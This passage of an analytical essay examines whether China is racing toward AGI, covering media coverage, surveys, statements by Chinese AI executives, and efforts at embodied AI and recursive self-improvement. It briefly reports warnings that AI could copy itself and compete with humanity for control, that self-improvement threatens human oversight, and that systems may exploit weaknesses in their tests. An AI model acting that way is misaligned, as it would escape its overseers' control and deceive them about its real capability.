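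A columnist on the commercial technology site DoNews went further. In *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, he compared superintelligence to the Nine Yin Manual, a martial-arts text in a Jin Yong novel that fighters kill one another to possess. The master Wang Chongyang wins a contest for the manual, then locks it away and forbids his disciples to study it. The columnist thinks fears about superintelligence are well founded, but he doubts that Amodei fits Wang's role, which required him to be good enough to command respect, make no money from the manual, and be accepted as judge by every school.

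The same columnist wrote that whoever controls the most advanced models controls the power to define the future, which is close to President Trump's "whoever wins AI wins". The column appeared on a Chinese commercial site, where the party had no obvious need to place it. It shows that the idea of a decisive lead circulates in Chinese-language media, but we can't infer from one columnist how many officials share it.

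September's coverage gives mixed results on the three tests that the *AI 2027* researchers proposed. Foreign warnings about superhuman AI reached readers through party outlets, and opinions differed from one layer to another. Neither suggests a state guarding a secret race. Party outlets did repeat an official message about AI and the United States, with small variations, but that message was that America wanted to hold China back, and it contained no claim about AGI.

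### What the surveys asked

Polls can reach people who never write about AI, but pollsters have asked them about everyday AI products. The fullest recent collection of results is the public-opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It draws on a poll by the market-research firm Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Ipsos gave people statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" and recorded how many agreed.

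People in China and Indonesia were the most likely to be excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. In China, 78% thought AI would help them get things done in less time, compared with 56% worldwide. More than 80% expected AI products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks had risen by nine percentage points since 2022. Chinese respondents were also among the more hopeful about AI's effect on jobs.

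It is somewhat unclear who these Chinese respondents were. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data separately and may not have published it. One of the chapter's charts plots 31 countries, so the 30-country total probably excludes the Chinese sample, and Stanford HAI doesn't give that sample's size. The timing may also matter, because Ipsos ran the poll about two months after DeepSeek had become a source of national pride and a year before the lobster craze.

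The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger survey, asking 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work, including whether they relied on its output for decisions and were comfortable giving it information. Over 80% of the employees surveyed in China said they used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, and a similar share trusted it. Worldwide, 58% of employees reported using it that often.

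Stanford HAI also reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a median of 27% across 25 countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. China was not one of the countries surveyed, so these figures reflect foreign opinion, though people sometimes mistake them for Chinese opinion.

None of the questions reported for China is about AGI. Ipsos used 11 general statements, covering excitement, nervousness, trust, understanding and effects on daily life. Its closest question to AGI was how likely AI was to replace the respondent's job within five years. Worldwide, 11% answered "very likely", but Stanford HAI gives no separate figure for China. Even that question would be a loose substitute for one about AGI, because a call-centre worker could expect to lose her job to an ordinary chatbot, and someone who believes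 in AGI might think their own job is safe for a while.

The Melbourne survey was online, and such surveys tend to overrepresent younger, more urban and better-educated people, especially in emerging economies. In Nigeria, for example, the sample was much more urban and educated than the population. The differences between countries persisted after the researchers controlled for age and education, which is reassuring about those two biases, but no adjustment can show what people who aren't online think. A survey of employees also leaves out pensioners, students and the unemployed, all of whom appeared in the coverage of OpenClaw. Some Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and we can't estimate how many from the published results.

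The results therefore suggest that Chinese people who answer online surveys use AI a lot and like it. They don't show whether those people have heard of AGI, expect it soon or want China to develop it first.

### Two headlines about one country

People outside China mostly get their idea of a Chinese AGI race from headlines, and two from 2026 are hard to reconcile. In June the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), where the "holy grail" is recursive self-improvement. In September Axios described China as "waging a much different war for AI supremacy than the U.S." in the subheading of *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

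Chow's text is more cautious than the headline. Chow explains the logic of a race, in which the first country or company to build self-improving AI would leave the others far behind, and reports that American companies have made building such AI a priority. Leading Chinese companies and researchers, Chow writes, are "beginning to broach the subject". The main opening example is a March talk to policymakers and investors by Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model. She said that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, and that her field had begun to see a practical path to it.

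Luo's remarks are good evidence that a prominent Chinese developer takes self-improvement seriously and says so in front of officials. Saying that China is racing is a much stronger claim, because it means the country is competing to get there first. Luo was speaking at a state-backed technology event with investors in the audience, and forecasting a trend does not commit a company's chips to it.

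VandeHei's evidence is about the government. He counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March, five times as many as in the previous plan, and notes that computing power has its own chapter. He cites a goal of spreading AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and points to China's lead in electricity supply, industrial robots and drones. He concludes that Beijing is obsessed with control and adoption, and America with building superior AI faster.

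The adoption goal best supports his subheading, because it is specific and has a date. The word count shows only that AI has become more important to planners. A Five-Year Plan deals with the whole economy, so it would cover factories and services at length even if the leadership were also paying for a crash programme to build AGI. Robots and power stations would be useful both for adopting AI and for building AGI.

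VandeHei also weakens his own contrast by writing that both countries agree that whichever has the most powerful AI will hold power, set global standards and win the coming decades. If Chinese leaders did believe this, they would have a strong reason to race, whatever their adoption targets. But he cites no source for the claim, and it may describe Washington's thinking better than Beijing's.

Both writers could still be right, since Chow is describing developers at companies such as Xiaomi and VandeHei the party and its planners.

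VandeHei's claim that China "doesn't get spooled up" about rogue AI ending humanity is not well supported. A September *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Mint (2026), quotes a 2025 warning from China's cyberspace regulator that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The *Global Times* editorial also treated loss of control as a real danger. VandeHei's claim that the regime worries about AI turning against it is better supported. He cites a warning by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, about threats to the party's rule. But looking for such threats is Chen's job, so his speech can't show that they are what the leadership fears most.

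The *Journal*'s reporters offer a third picture, in which China recognises the danger but wants to catch up first. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories told them that an existential threat seemed distant because their models still trailed American ones by months or more. Qian, who studied the Way to AGI wiki, suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. She added that Chinese researchers lack the same culture of studying AI's effects on society.

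This interpretation fits the Chinese coverage better than either headline because it explains how officials can publish warnings about runaway AI and still refuse to slow down. It doesn't settle whether they want to catch up commercially or reach AGI first.

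## What do the heads of Chinese AI companies say they are building?

The heads of China's AI laboratories talk about AGI more openly than the country's officials do. Early in 2025 ChinaTalk collected some of their statements. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat across China in the 1930s, which suggests a long ordeal more than a sprint. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Zhipu (Z.ai), wanted to "plan for AGI based on large models" and to "lead the world". In these quotations, only Tang mentioned getting ahead of anyone, and none of the four explained what he meant by AGI.

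### What they mean by the word

In a conversation translated by Geopolitechs as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investors' website Xueqiu, that AGI had been the company's goal from its first day, but that nobody has an authoritative definition of it. In his view, AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities, and engineers can work backwards from that standard to the abilities a model still lacks. He thought AGI was probably achievable if people didn't define it "in some absurd way", and he gave no date.

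That is a much lower bar than the USCC's superhuman standard. Zhang also doubted that one company would take the whole market, though he expected the number of competitors to shrink. Someone who expects several companies to share the rewards has less reason to race than someone who expects the first to take everything.

At Fudan University's Shanghai Forum, MiniMax's vice president, Xue (2026), described AGI as "an agent capable of passing generalized Turing Tests". In the original Turing test, a person tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a machine. MiniMax extends the idea to pictures, video and sound, and so it trains models for all of them. Xue also described five levels of progress, from casual chat to a model that could run a large organisation. He thought current models were approaching the third, where an agent plans a task and delivers the result.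 He said MiniMax's mission was "not to become a super-intelligent machine or system" but to share the benefits of AI with everyone.

MiniMax and Zhipu could therefore announce that they had reached AGI, as they define it, while their models still trailed the best human experts.

### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

In early 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's ultimate goal and said it would be able to match more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasoned that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, AGI "would create the world's largest industry".

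He went further on 24 September 2025, in a keynote at Alibaba's annual technology conference. He defined AGI as a system with "general human-level cognition" and said its arrival now appeared inevitable. He said AGI would be only the beginning, and that AI would go on to become superintelligence, which he defined as AI that exceeds human intelligence and can improve itself. This would produce "super-scientists" able to cure diseases and invent new materials. He described three stages on the way to superintelligence: models first learn from people, then use tools to assist people, and finally learn directly from the physical world and surpass humans.

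Afra Wang, who had interviewed the engineer H, published the speech with a commentary. She considered it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Big Chinese companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when regulators stopped Alibaba's affiliate Ant from selling shares after a speech by Jack Ma. Wu rarely speaks in public. Wang thought he believed what he said. Her editor at ChinaTalk also found his delivery sincere, but thought investors were a better explanation for the new tone. Alibaba's shares had jumped because of growth in its cloud business and its renewed promise to spend heavily on AI.

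The end of the speech supports the editor's view. Wu called tokens "the new electricity" and presented Alibaba Cloud as one of the few companies in the world able to supply everything from chips to models to data centres. If superintelligence needs as much computing as he said, customers will have to rent more of it, and Alibaba sells it. He gave no date for AGI or superintelligence, and he didn't mention the United States or the need to beat anyone.

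Wu's terms also shifted within weeks. In September, the second of his three stages was AI that uses tools, and AGI was still on its way. On 7 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he called the second stage AGI and said the industry was now entering it, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). The reporter paraphrased him as saying that AGI was "a present reality". If the report is accurate, Wu probably lowered his standard for AGI, since nothing in those six weeks looked like the arrival of human-level AI.

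The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) treats Wu's September claim as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". It argues that Chinese firms align their strategies with national directives. Alibaba's plan to make its model an open "Android" for AI, for example, fits Beijing's push for national computing infrastructure. But a cloud company would want its model to become the standard even without a directive. Wu was also not repeating an official slogan when he talked about superintelligence. An executive who only wanted to please Beijing would have talked about AI in factories and hospitals. The government had published its main AI Plus document a month before Wu's claim, and Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy whom Wang quotes, found that it "doesn't cite AGI as the driver"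 of the changes it describes.

### Doubters

Robin Li of Baidu said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach that level. Baidu also trains large models and rents out cloud computing, so Li had many of the same commercial reasons as Wu to talk up AGI. His doubts suggest that commercial interest alone doesn't determine what executives say. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI backed away from building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, which is more telling than a statement of doubt.

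Allen Zhu is the best-known investor to have moved toward believing in AGI. In 2024 he called believers in AGI "delusional" and saw "no point" in dealing with China's generative-AI start-ups. In February 2025 he said, "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." DeepSeek's success was a good reason to change his mind about Chinese start-ups, but it was little evidence of when machines would match people at most tasks. He also did not commit any money when he made the remark.

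### AGI-Next

Several of these people met in Beijing on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit co-hosted by Tsinghua and Zhipu. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin gave talks, as did Lin Junyang, who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI and joined Tencent. Tang, Lin and Yao then joined Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on a panel. DeepSeek sent nobody. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half the proceedings.

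Tang warned his guests against celebrating the success of Chinese open models. American companies keep most of their models closed, he said, so comparing only open models makes China look stronger than it is, and "our gap might still be widening". Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) gave business readers a similar warning.

The moderator, Li Guangmi, then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this "a dangerous question", since speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. Pressed for a number, he said 20% and added that even this was very optimistic. (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported "less than 20 percent", but the figure in the transcript is 20%.) His main reason was computing power. He thought the United States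 might have 10 to 100 times as much, and that American laboratories put a huge share of it into research on next-generation models, while his own team used most of its chips to meet delivery commitments.

Yao thought the probability "quite high" but gave no figure. It was his first public appearance for Tencent, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), which may have encouraged him to be upbeat. He said China would need its own advanced lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), business customers willing to pay for software, and more people prepared to take risks. He also said Chinese teams can reproduce a proven method within months but hesitate to work on something like long-term memory, because nobody knows whether it can be done. When Li asked which company was most likely to find the next big method, Yao named OpenAI.

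Yang Qiang gave no figure either. He pointed out that the internet also began in the United States, and that China caught up and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. Tang put his hope in younger researchers who dare to take risks.

Lin's 20% is an estimate of who will lead the industry, a question that would make sense even if AGI were impossible. Long odds don't rule out a race, because a company might accept one chance in five if it expected the winner to take everything. But no panellist in the translated discussion described such a prize. Lin said that "what people now call AGI" was really about solving unusual problems, such as one for which a user has searched everywhere without finding help. Yao expected AI to develop the ability to learn for itself gradually, not in a sudden leap.

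Yang Zhilin made the most sweeping statement. He quoted an answer from Kimi, his company's chatbot, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Zhang Bo, a respected Tsinghua computer scientist, closed the meeting by discussing the fear that machines might become conscious. He said that people who run companies may not need to think that far ahead.

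The speakers' modesty is more convincing than boasting would have been, particularly from Tang, whose company had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange two days earlier. But admitting a gap can also be a way of asking for help. Tang said the government might be able to give talented people more time for real innovation, and Li ended the panel by calling for more money and computing power for "China's AGI industry".

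### What AGI talk is worth

Zhipu's share sale shows how AGI can help to raise money. The company raised $552 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Zhipu and MiniMax were both losing money under pressure from research costs and price wars, and had turned to the stock market unusually early because tensions with the United States had hurt venture funding. They therefore had to persuade investors to buy shares based on their future prospects.

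uSMART, a Hong Kong broker, told retail investors that Zhipu was founded with "a bold vision to pursue AGI innovation in China". It also described the company's business as "general-purpose large models (AGI)". In that phrase the broker joined the two meanings of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, so a customer might have thought he was buying a share in human-level AI when the company was offering a share in a language-model business.

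According to China Daily (2026), Zhipu planned in its prospectus to spend 70% of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models, including reasoning models and agents, and part of the remainder on the platform through which customers use them. A company would make those investments whether it was building AGI or only wanted to sell better software. The plan is still stronger evidence of Zhipu's intentions than its founding vision, because investors can check the company's spending against the plan.

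On 31 March 2026 Knowledge Atlas, as Zhipu is formally called, gave its shareholders a formula: "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". This means the value of AGI depends on how capable the best model is and how much people use it. In the Xueqiu interview, Zhang Peng had described AGI as a standard that AI would one day meet. The formula sets no such standard, and any rise in usage counts as progress. Both statements were meant for investors, but only the formula lets Zhipu report progress every quarter. Zhipu also plans to list in Shanghai, Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*, so it will have more investors to persuade.

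The AGI label can also attract public money. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 2023 contest in Anhui province for applications of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in which some winners could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. The subsidies gave even start-ups with ordinary chatbots a reason to use the term.

The goal of building AGI probably also helps with hiring, though the evidence is thinner. ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports Liang Wenfeng as saying that keeping his team stable is the one thing he can't compromise on, and that releasing models openly gives his staff a sense of achievement and holds them together. A shared pursuit of AGI would presumably do the same.

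### Liang Wenfeng and his investors

Liang made those remarks at a four-hour online meeting in May 2026, when DeepSeek was raising money from outsiders for the first time. A transcript leaked in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected answers and notes that Liang has not confirmed the recording. The main theme is probably genuine, because a month before the leak Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI.

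In the leaked version, Liang says that DeepSeek has a single main line of work, AGI, and that "restraint is a strategy". He says the company stays out of video generation, 3D models and the race to build the next super-app to raise its chances of reaching AGI. State-owned Yicai also reported that he put AGI ahead of maximising profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The other executives mostly avoid such statements about priority. Liang also reassured his audience that DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped, adding that "the government won't give me a single cent".

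He also contributed 40% of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) raised in the round. That is a costly signal, meaning an act that someone without the professed aim would be unlikely to take. But the investment also benefited him in other ways. By leading the round, he kept control of a company that investors valued at roughly $52 billion, at least 50 times the few hundred million dollars he hoped to earn from business customers this year. The promise of AGI helps to justify that valuation, and he gains the most from it.

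ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes that Liang means what he says, as H had told Afra Wang months earlier, but that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". His researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half their hours on projects they choose. Liang said there was no critical point at which AGI would arrive, though AI that speeds up AI research might make progress less even. He gave no date. He hopes to cut the United States' lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power, and says nothing about overtaking it. He thinks that if AI grows to a tenth of the economy, history will abandon anyone who tries to keep the gains for himself.

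Liang may be relaxed about time because he is behind. ChinaTalk points out that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over, and Liang told the investors that computing power was his biggest constraint.

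## What kind of AGI are Chinese researchers trying to build?

Liang Wenfeng and his rivals say more about wanting AGI than about how to build it, but scientists have said more about the method. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, found that many of them expect AI to reach human level by acting in the physical world through robots and learning from the results, an approach called embodied AI. The leading American laboratories expect to get there mainly through software, using the recursive self-improvement (RSI) that worries Amodei. Chinese laboratories are pursuing RSI too. Qian noticed in early 2026 that they avoided the term, but several were using it openly by the end of the year.

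### Learning through a robot

Zhang Peng of Zhipu gave the clearest account of the embodied route in an interview shortly before his company sold shares. Engineers first build a brain that can handle language and images and judge physical situations, then give it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen around it, acts, and learns from the outcome, which Zhang said "forms a closed loop."

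To see how the steps connect, suppose a robot has to clear a wine glass from a table. A multimodal model, which works with pictures and sound as well as text, takes in the camera image and the instruction and proposes gripping the glass by the stem or the rim. A world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change after an action, forecasts the result of each grip. The robot tries the stem, and the glass slips. Before the robot tries again, engineers can retrain the world model so that its forecast is closer to what happened, and make the robot less likely to choose that grip.

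Each turn of this loop is slow. A program that writes code can run tests and find out within seconds whether the code works, while the robot needs a real glass and someone to clean up if it breaks. Engineers can speed up training in a simulator, but these researchers want robots because the physical world produces training data that simulations can hardly match. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that fixed data, however vast, can't take a model far beyond what people have already expressed. He expects that once AI works in enough physical settings, it will get the chance to build its own training infrastructure and redesign its own models.

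Wu's loop does not exist yet, but companies and local governments are building parts of it. Alibaba has launched RynnBrain, a "brain" for robots. Ant Group has released an open model for the same purpose, LingBot-VLA, which it presents as a step toward AGI. Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some of them remotely controlled by people.

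### Who believes in which part

Qian pieced the loop together from many people's statements, and most of those people endorse only some of it. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua scientist who spoke about machine consciousness at AGI-Next, has worked on embodied AI since the 1980s. He thinks most AI research has wrongly treated thinking as separate from the body. In his scheme, language models first interact with people, then AI agents with the virtual world, and finally embodied AI with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. Neither scheme requires a robot until the earlier stages are well advanced, so a laboratory that follows either one might spend years on chatbots and coding agents.

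Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and Turing Award winner, thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but he expects large models to remain the foundation for everything else, including robots. Zhu Songchun, who spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles and now heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), takes a different approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks". He regards emotions and language as the true embodiment of human intelligence, and his institute wants AI to build its own system of values from human examples while taking part in human society.

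American chip controls matter more if Yao is right, because Chinese laboratories would then need as many chips as American ones, as well as robots. On Zhu's view, a laboratory with few chips could still build AGI.

Others leave parts out or add them. Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had bet on mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language, and he has shown no clear interest in robots. Zhang Peng himself treats coding agents as central at Zhipu, which has only begun to invest in physical AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, another Tsinghua professor, adds a biological stage after the robots. The state-affiliated Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, thinks the key ability is interacting with people in the real world.

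Qian acknowledges that these people have mixed motives, including commercial ones, but she thinks so many similar designs suggest more than coordinated messaging. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because their views are not independent. Zhang Bo, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang all work at Tsinghua, and Zhipu began there. Companies outside China are also pursuing parts of these designs. Google DeepMind is building world models, and Nvidia and Tesla are investing heavily in robots. Chinese researchers differ in how rarely they present coding as the decisive step.

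She attributes this partly to the chip shortage. Researchers who can't get enough chips have reason to favour a theory in which chips matter less and China's factories and many deployed robots become an advantage. That explains the theory's appeal, but it isn't evidence that robots need less computing power. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, seems to doubt that they do. He told a conference in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026 that very large computing facilities and the capacity to make chips would be among the keys to competing in the field, according to 联合早报's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026).

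Qian expects the embodied loop to take much longer than the months that many American executives talk about. Zhang Peng was also cautious when asked about superintelligence in 2025, saying that by 2030 AI might surpass people in one or several fields but would probably still trail them in many others, according to Liberal.gr's *«Δύσκολο» το να επιτευχθεί η Τεχνητή Υπερνοημοσύνη μέχρι το 2030*. Wang expects faster progress. In August he thought robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two or three years at the earliest and perhaps in ten. By 12 October his earliest estimate was one or two years, and ten days later, at Unitree's own event for business partners, it was the following year.

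Wang also described a way of joining the two routes. Unitree's robots can plan a path and follow it fairly well, but they often fail to grasp unfamiliar objects. The company is trying to have AI models write the code, collect the data and retrain repeatedly in a test environment, while a person gives "an occasional push" and some feedback. In the video he showed, GPT-6, an American model, trained the robots. At least in that demonstration, progress on the embodied route depended on progress in software developed abroad.

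### Software that does AI research

Many systems improve without improving recursively. A recommendation engine gets better each day as it learns from users' clicks, but it gets no better at improving itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilisational risk, gives the usual test, which is that the improvements in one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. AI doing more of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

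The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published an early Chinese example in September 2025. Its system, which the institute called a "self-evolving closed loop", records how AI agents use tools in real work and feeds the records directly into model training. The institute also said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. That number means little unless we know how many of the designs beat the standard ones, and researchers have used computers to search for such designs for about a decade. Feeding the records back into training is closer to recursion, because a model that learns from its own work might do better in the next round.

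Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve, which proposes a change to a model's design, training data or learning method, runs an experiment, analyses the result and starts again. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that it redesigned a model's attention mechanism, the part that weighs how much each word matters to the others. The new design raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. These figures compare the size of two gains, not their speed, so they don't support New Atlas' claim that the system was nearly three times faster at improving itself. They also don't show that ASI-Evolve became a better researcher. Xu Weixian, one of its developers, said that people always supply the initial aim and the core ideas.

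In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of the new code committed to its shared codebase, the figure that sounds most like automated AI research. Anthropic later reported almost the same share for its merged code in May. Hardly anyone believes the two companies are about equally close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), so the share of code written by AI is probably a poor measure of progress toward it.

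The share is a poor measure because lines of code differ greatly in importance. If an engineer has AI write 1,000 lines of routine tests and writes by hand the 50 lines that change how a model learns, AI has written 95% of the code but done almost none of the research. MiniMax also makes consumer apps, so some of its code probably has nothing to do with training models. Its claim is still good evidence that the company uses coding agents heavily, as Zhipu and Moonshot AI are trying to do.

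### From "self-evolution" to RSI

The Shanghai institute and MiniMax are Qian's two examples of laboratories that were, by most technical readings, trying to do RSI without calling it that. The institute wrote about agents' abilities and the government's goals for adopting AI. MiniMax said only that it was close to "infinite agent scaling". Qian didn't think they were hiding their ambitions, because automating code is useful to any software company, whatever it believes about AGI. (What analysts should make of such silence is a question for later.)

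Within months, MiniMax and Zhipu were describing their work in terms of self-improvement. MiniMax titled an article about its 2.7 model "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution" and described how the model updated its memory and built skills while it ran training experiments. In July, Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in a memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term sales, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. He named "fully self training" as one of four engines of its research and wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure". In September, Zhipu used the full term, 递归式自我改进 (recursive self-improvement), in a financing announcement.

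In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), a WeChat author who calls himself Capybara in Silicon Valley observed in November that the term had suddenly moved from research papers to AI companies' official websites. His main examples were American: Anthropic's June essay on AI that builds itself, and OpenAI's September announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Qu Ao, who used to work on ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, told 凤凰网 in *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) that only partial loops work today and that the label is still a gimmick. The change in wording is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese ambitions than it seems. Companies may have adopted the term because American laboratories had made it respectable and investors recognised it.

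The strongest sign of serious interest is a preprint that Duan and colleagues posted in September 2026. They came from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. *The Last AI Built by Humans* proposes five levels of self-improvement. At the lowest, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. At higher levels, it chooses how to upgrade itself, then works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. At the top, it keeps refining the methods by which it improves AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond one task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify.

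The authors think software engineering offers a fairly clear path up these levels and robotics a much harder one. One would expect the opposite if Chinese researchers had all settled on the embodied route. The authors give no timetable. Their reasons for pursuing automation are commercial, since it could shorten development, cut labour and computing costs, and give a developer an edge over competitors.

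They also admit that building such systems could take so much computing power and human supervision that the gains wouldn't justify it. It is also hard to tell whether a system has become more capable or has learned to exploit weaknesses in its tests. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself "nonsense" and said that a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself in the real world. His objection is a strong one against the highest level, which nobody claims to have reached. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, adopted the scale within weeks and placed its own system at the first three levels.

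The low levels are so easy to reach that a company can honestly say it is doing self-improvement while its engineers make all the important decisions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a much stricter standard for its own top level, requiring an independent evaluator to show, under the same conditions each time, that every update brings a larger gain than the one before.

### Zhipu's smallest loop

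On 17 September 2026, Tang Jie described the most concrete Chinese case of AI helping to build AI. Zhipu had moved a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Two weeks after the model first ran on these chips, they were handling all its production traffic, and the system's throughput (the amount of text it can process in a given time) had risen 3.2-fold. An agent driven by the related model GLM-5.3 had worked on the system alongside the engineers, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026).

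Yicai reported that the agent had done most of the work, but 爱范儿 wrote that it had analysed bottlenecks, proposed solutions and made some of the code changes.

Tang says the agent usually got stuck because it didn't know why the system was performing worse, rather than because it couldn't write the code. A 20% fall in throughput doesn't show which component is at fault, and a full test of the system takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built small, quick checks that the agent could run itself to see whether a calculation was right, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions.

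凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) lists some of the results. The agent found that a step for moving data between chips was blocking other work because the program never released a lock. Fixing this cut the overhead of moving the data from over 30% to less than 1%. The agent also rewrote a routine that calculated the same quantity four times, making it 1.71 times faster.

The 3.2-fold gain is less surprising given that the starting point was a first attempt on unfamiliar chips with immature software. Faster service meant that GLM-5.3-Flash could answer more users, but nothing suggests that it gave better answers. Tang said that Zhipu was still far from RSI but that "the smallest loop" already existed, in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model. People still set the goals, build the checks and review every risky change.

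The loop could become recursive through training. Tang pointed out that each task the agent completes, together with its checks, can be used to train the agent's successors. Zhipu says it will train its next GLM model in environments that the current one built, partly on data that models generated and checked. The company would have a much stronger claim to a recursive loop if the next model turned out to be better at building environments.

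Nobody seems to have built an AI system that gets better at improving itself. Zhao Zhimin, a researcher who trained at Queen's University in Canada, surveyed the field in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (September 2026) and found no good public evidence, Chinese or American, that an improved system had become better at making the next improvement. He concluded that self-improvement loops do exist within fixed limits, such as one at the video company Kuaishou, where agents propose changes, write the code and help to test new versions on live users.

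Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion). 凤凰网 reported that 60% of it would go to recursive self-improvement (RSI). CNA described the same 60% as money for the next generation of GLM models and a "fully self-training system", a description that would include ordinary model development. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

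### Yao Shunyu's longer game

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, also expects AI to build AI but draws different conclusions. In Hong Kong on 7 November, he described three stages of AI in science, according to OhmyNews's *과학자를 위해 깔린 레드카펫* (2026). The first stage was specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The second was general language models that use search, code and calculation. In the third, agents will make whatever tools, software and models they need.

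An agent that makes its own models is doing AI research, so Yao's last stage resembles the software route. Ya-Qin Zhang, who chaired the session, then asked him how any company could keep its customers when the best model changes every three to six months. Yao answered that the lasting advantage comes from products. He said an assistant inside WeChat that knew a user's schedule, friends and habits could compete without using the best model in the world. His answer suggests that he doesn't expect the first self-improving AI to leave every rival behind.

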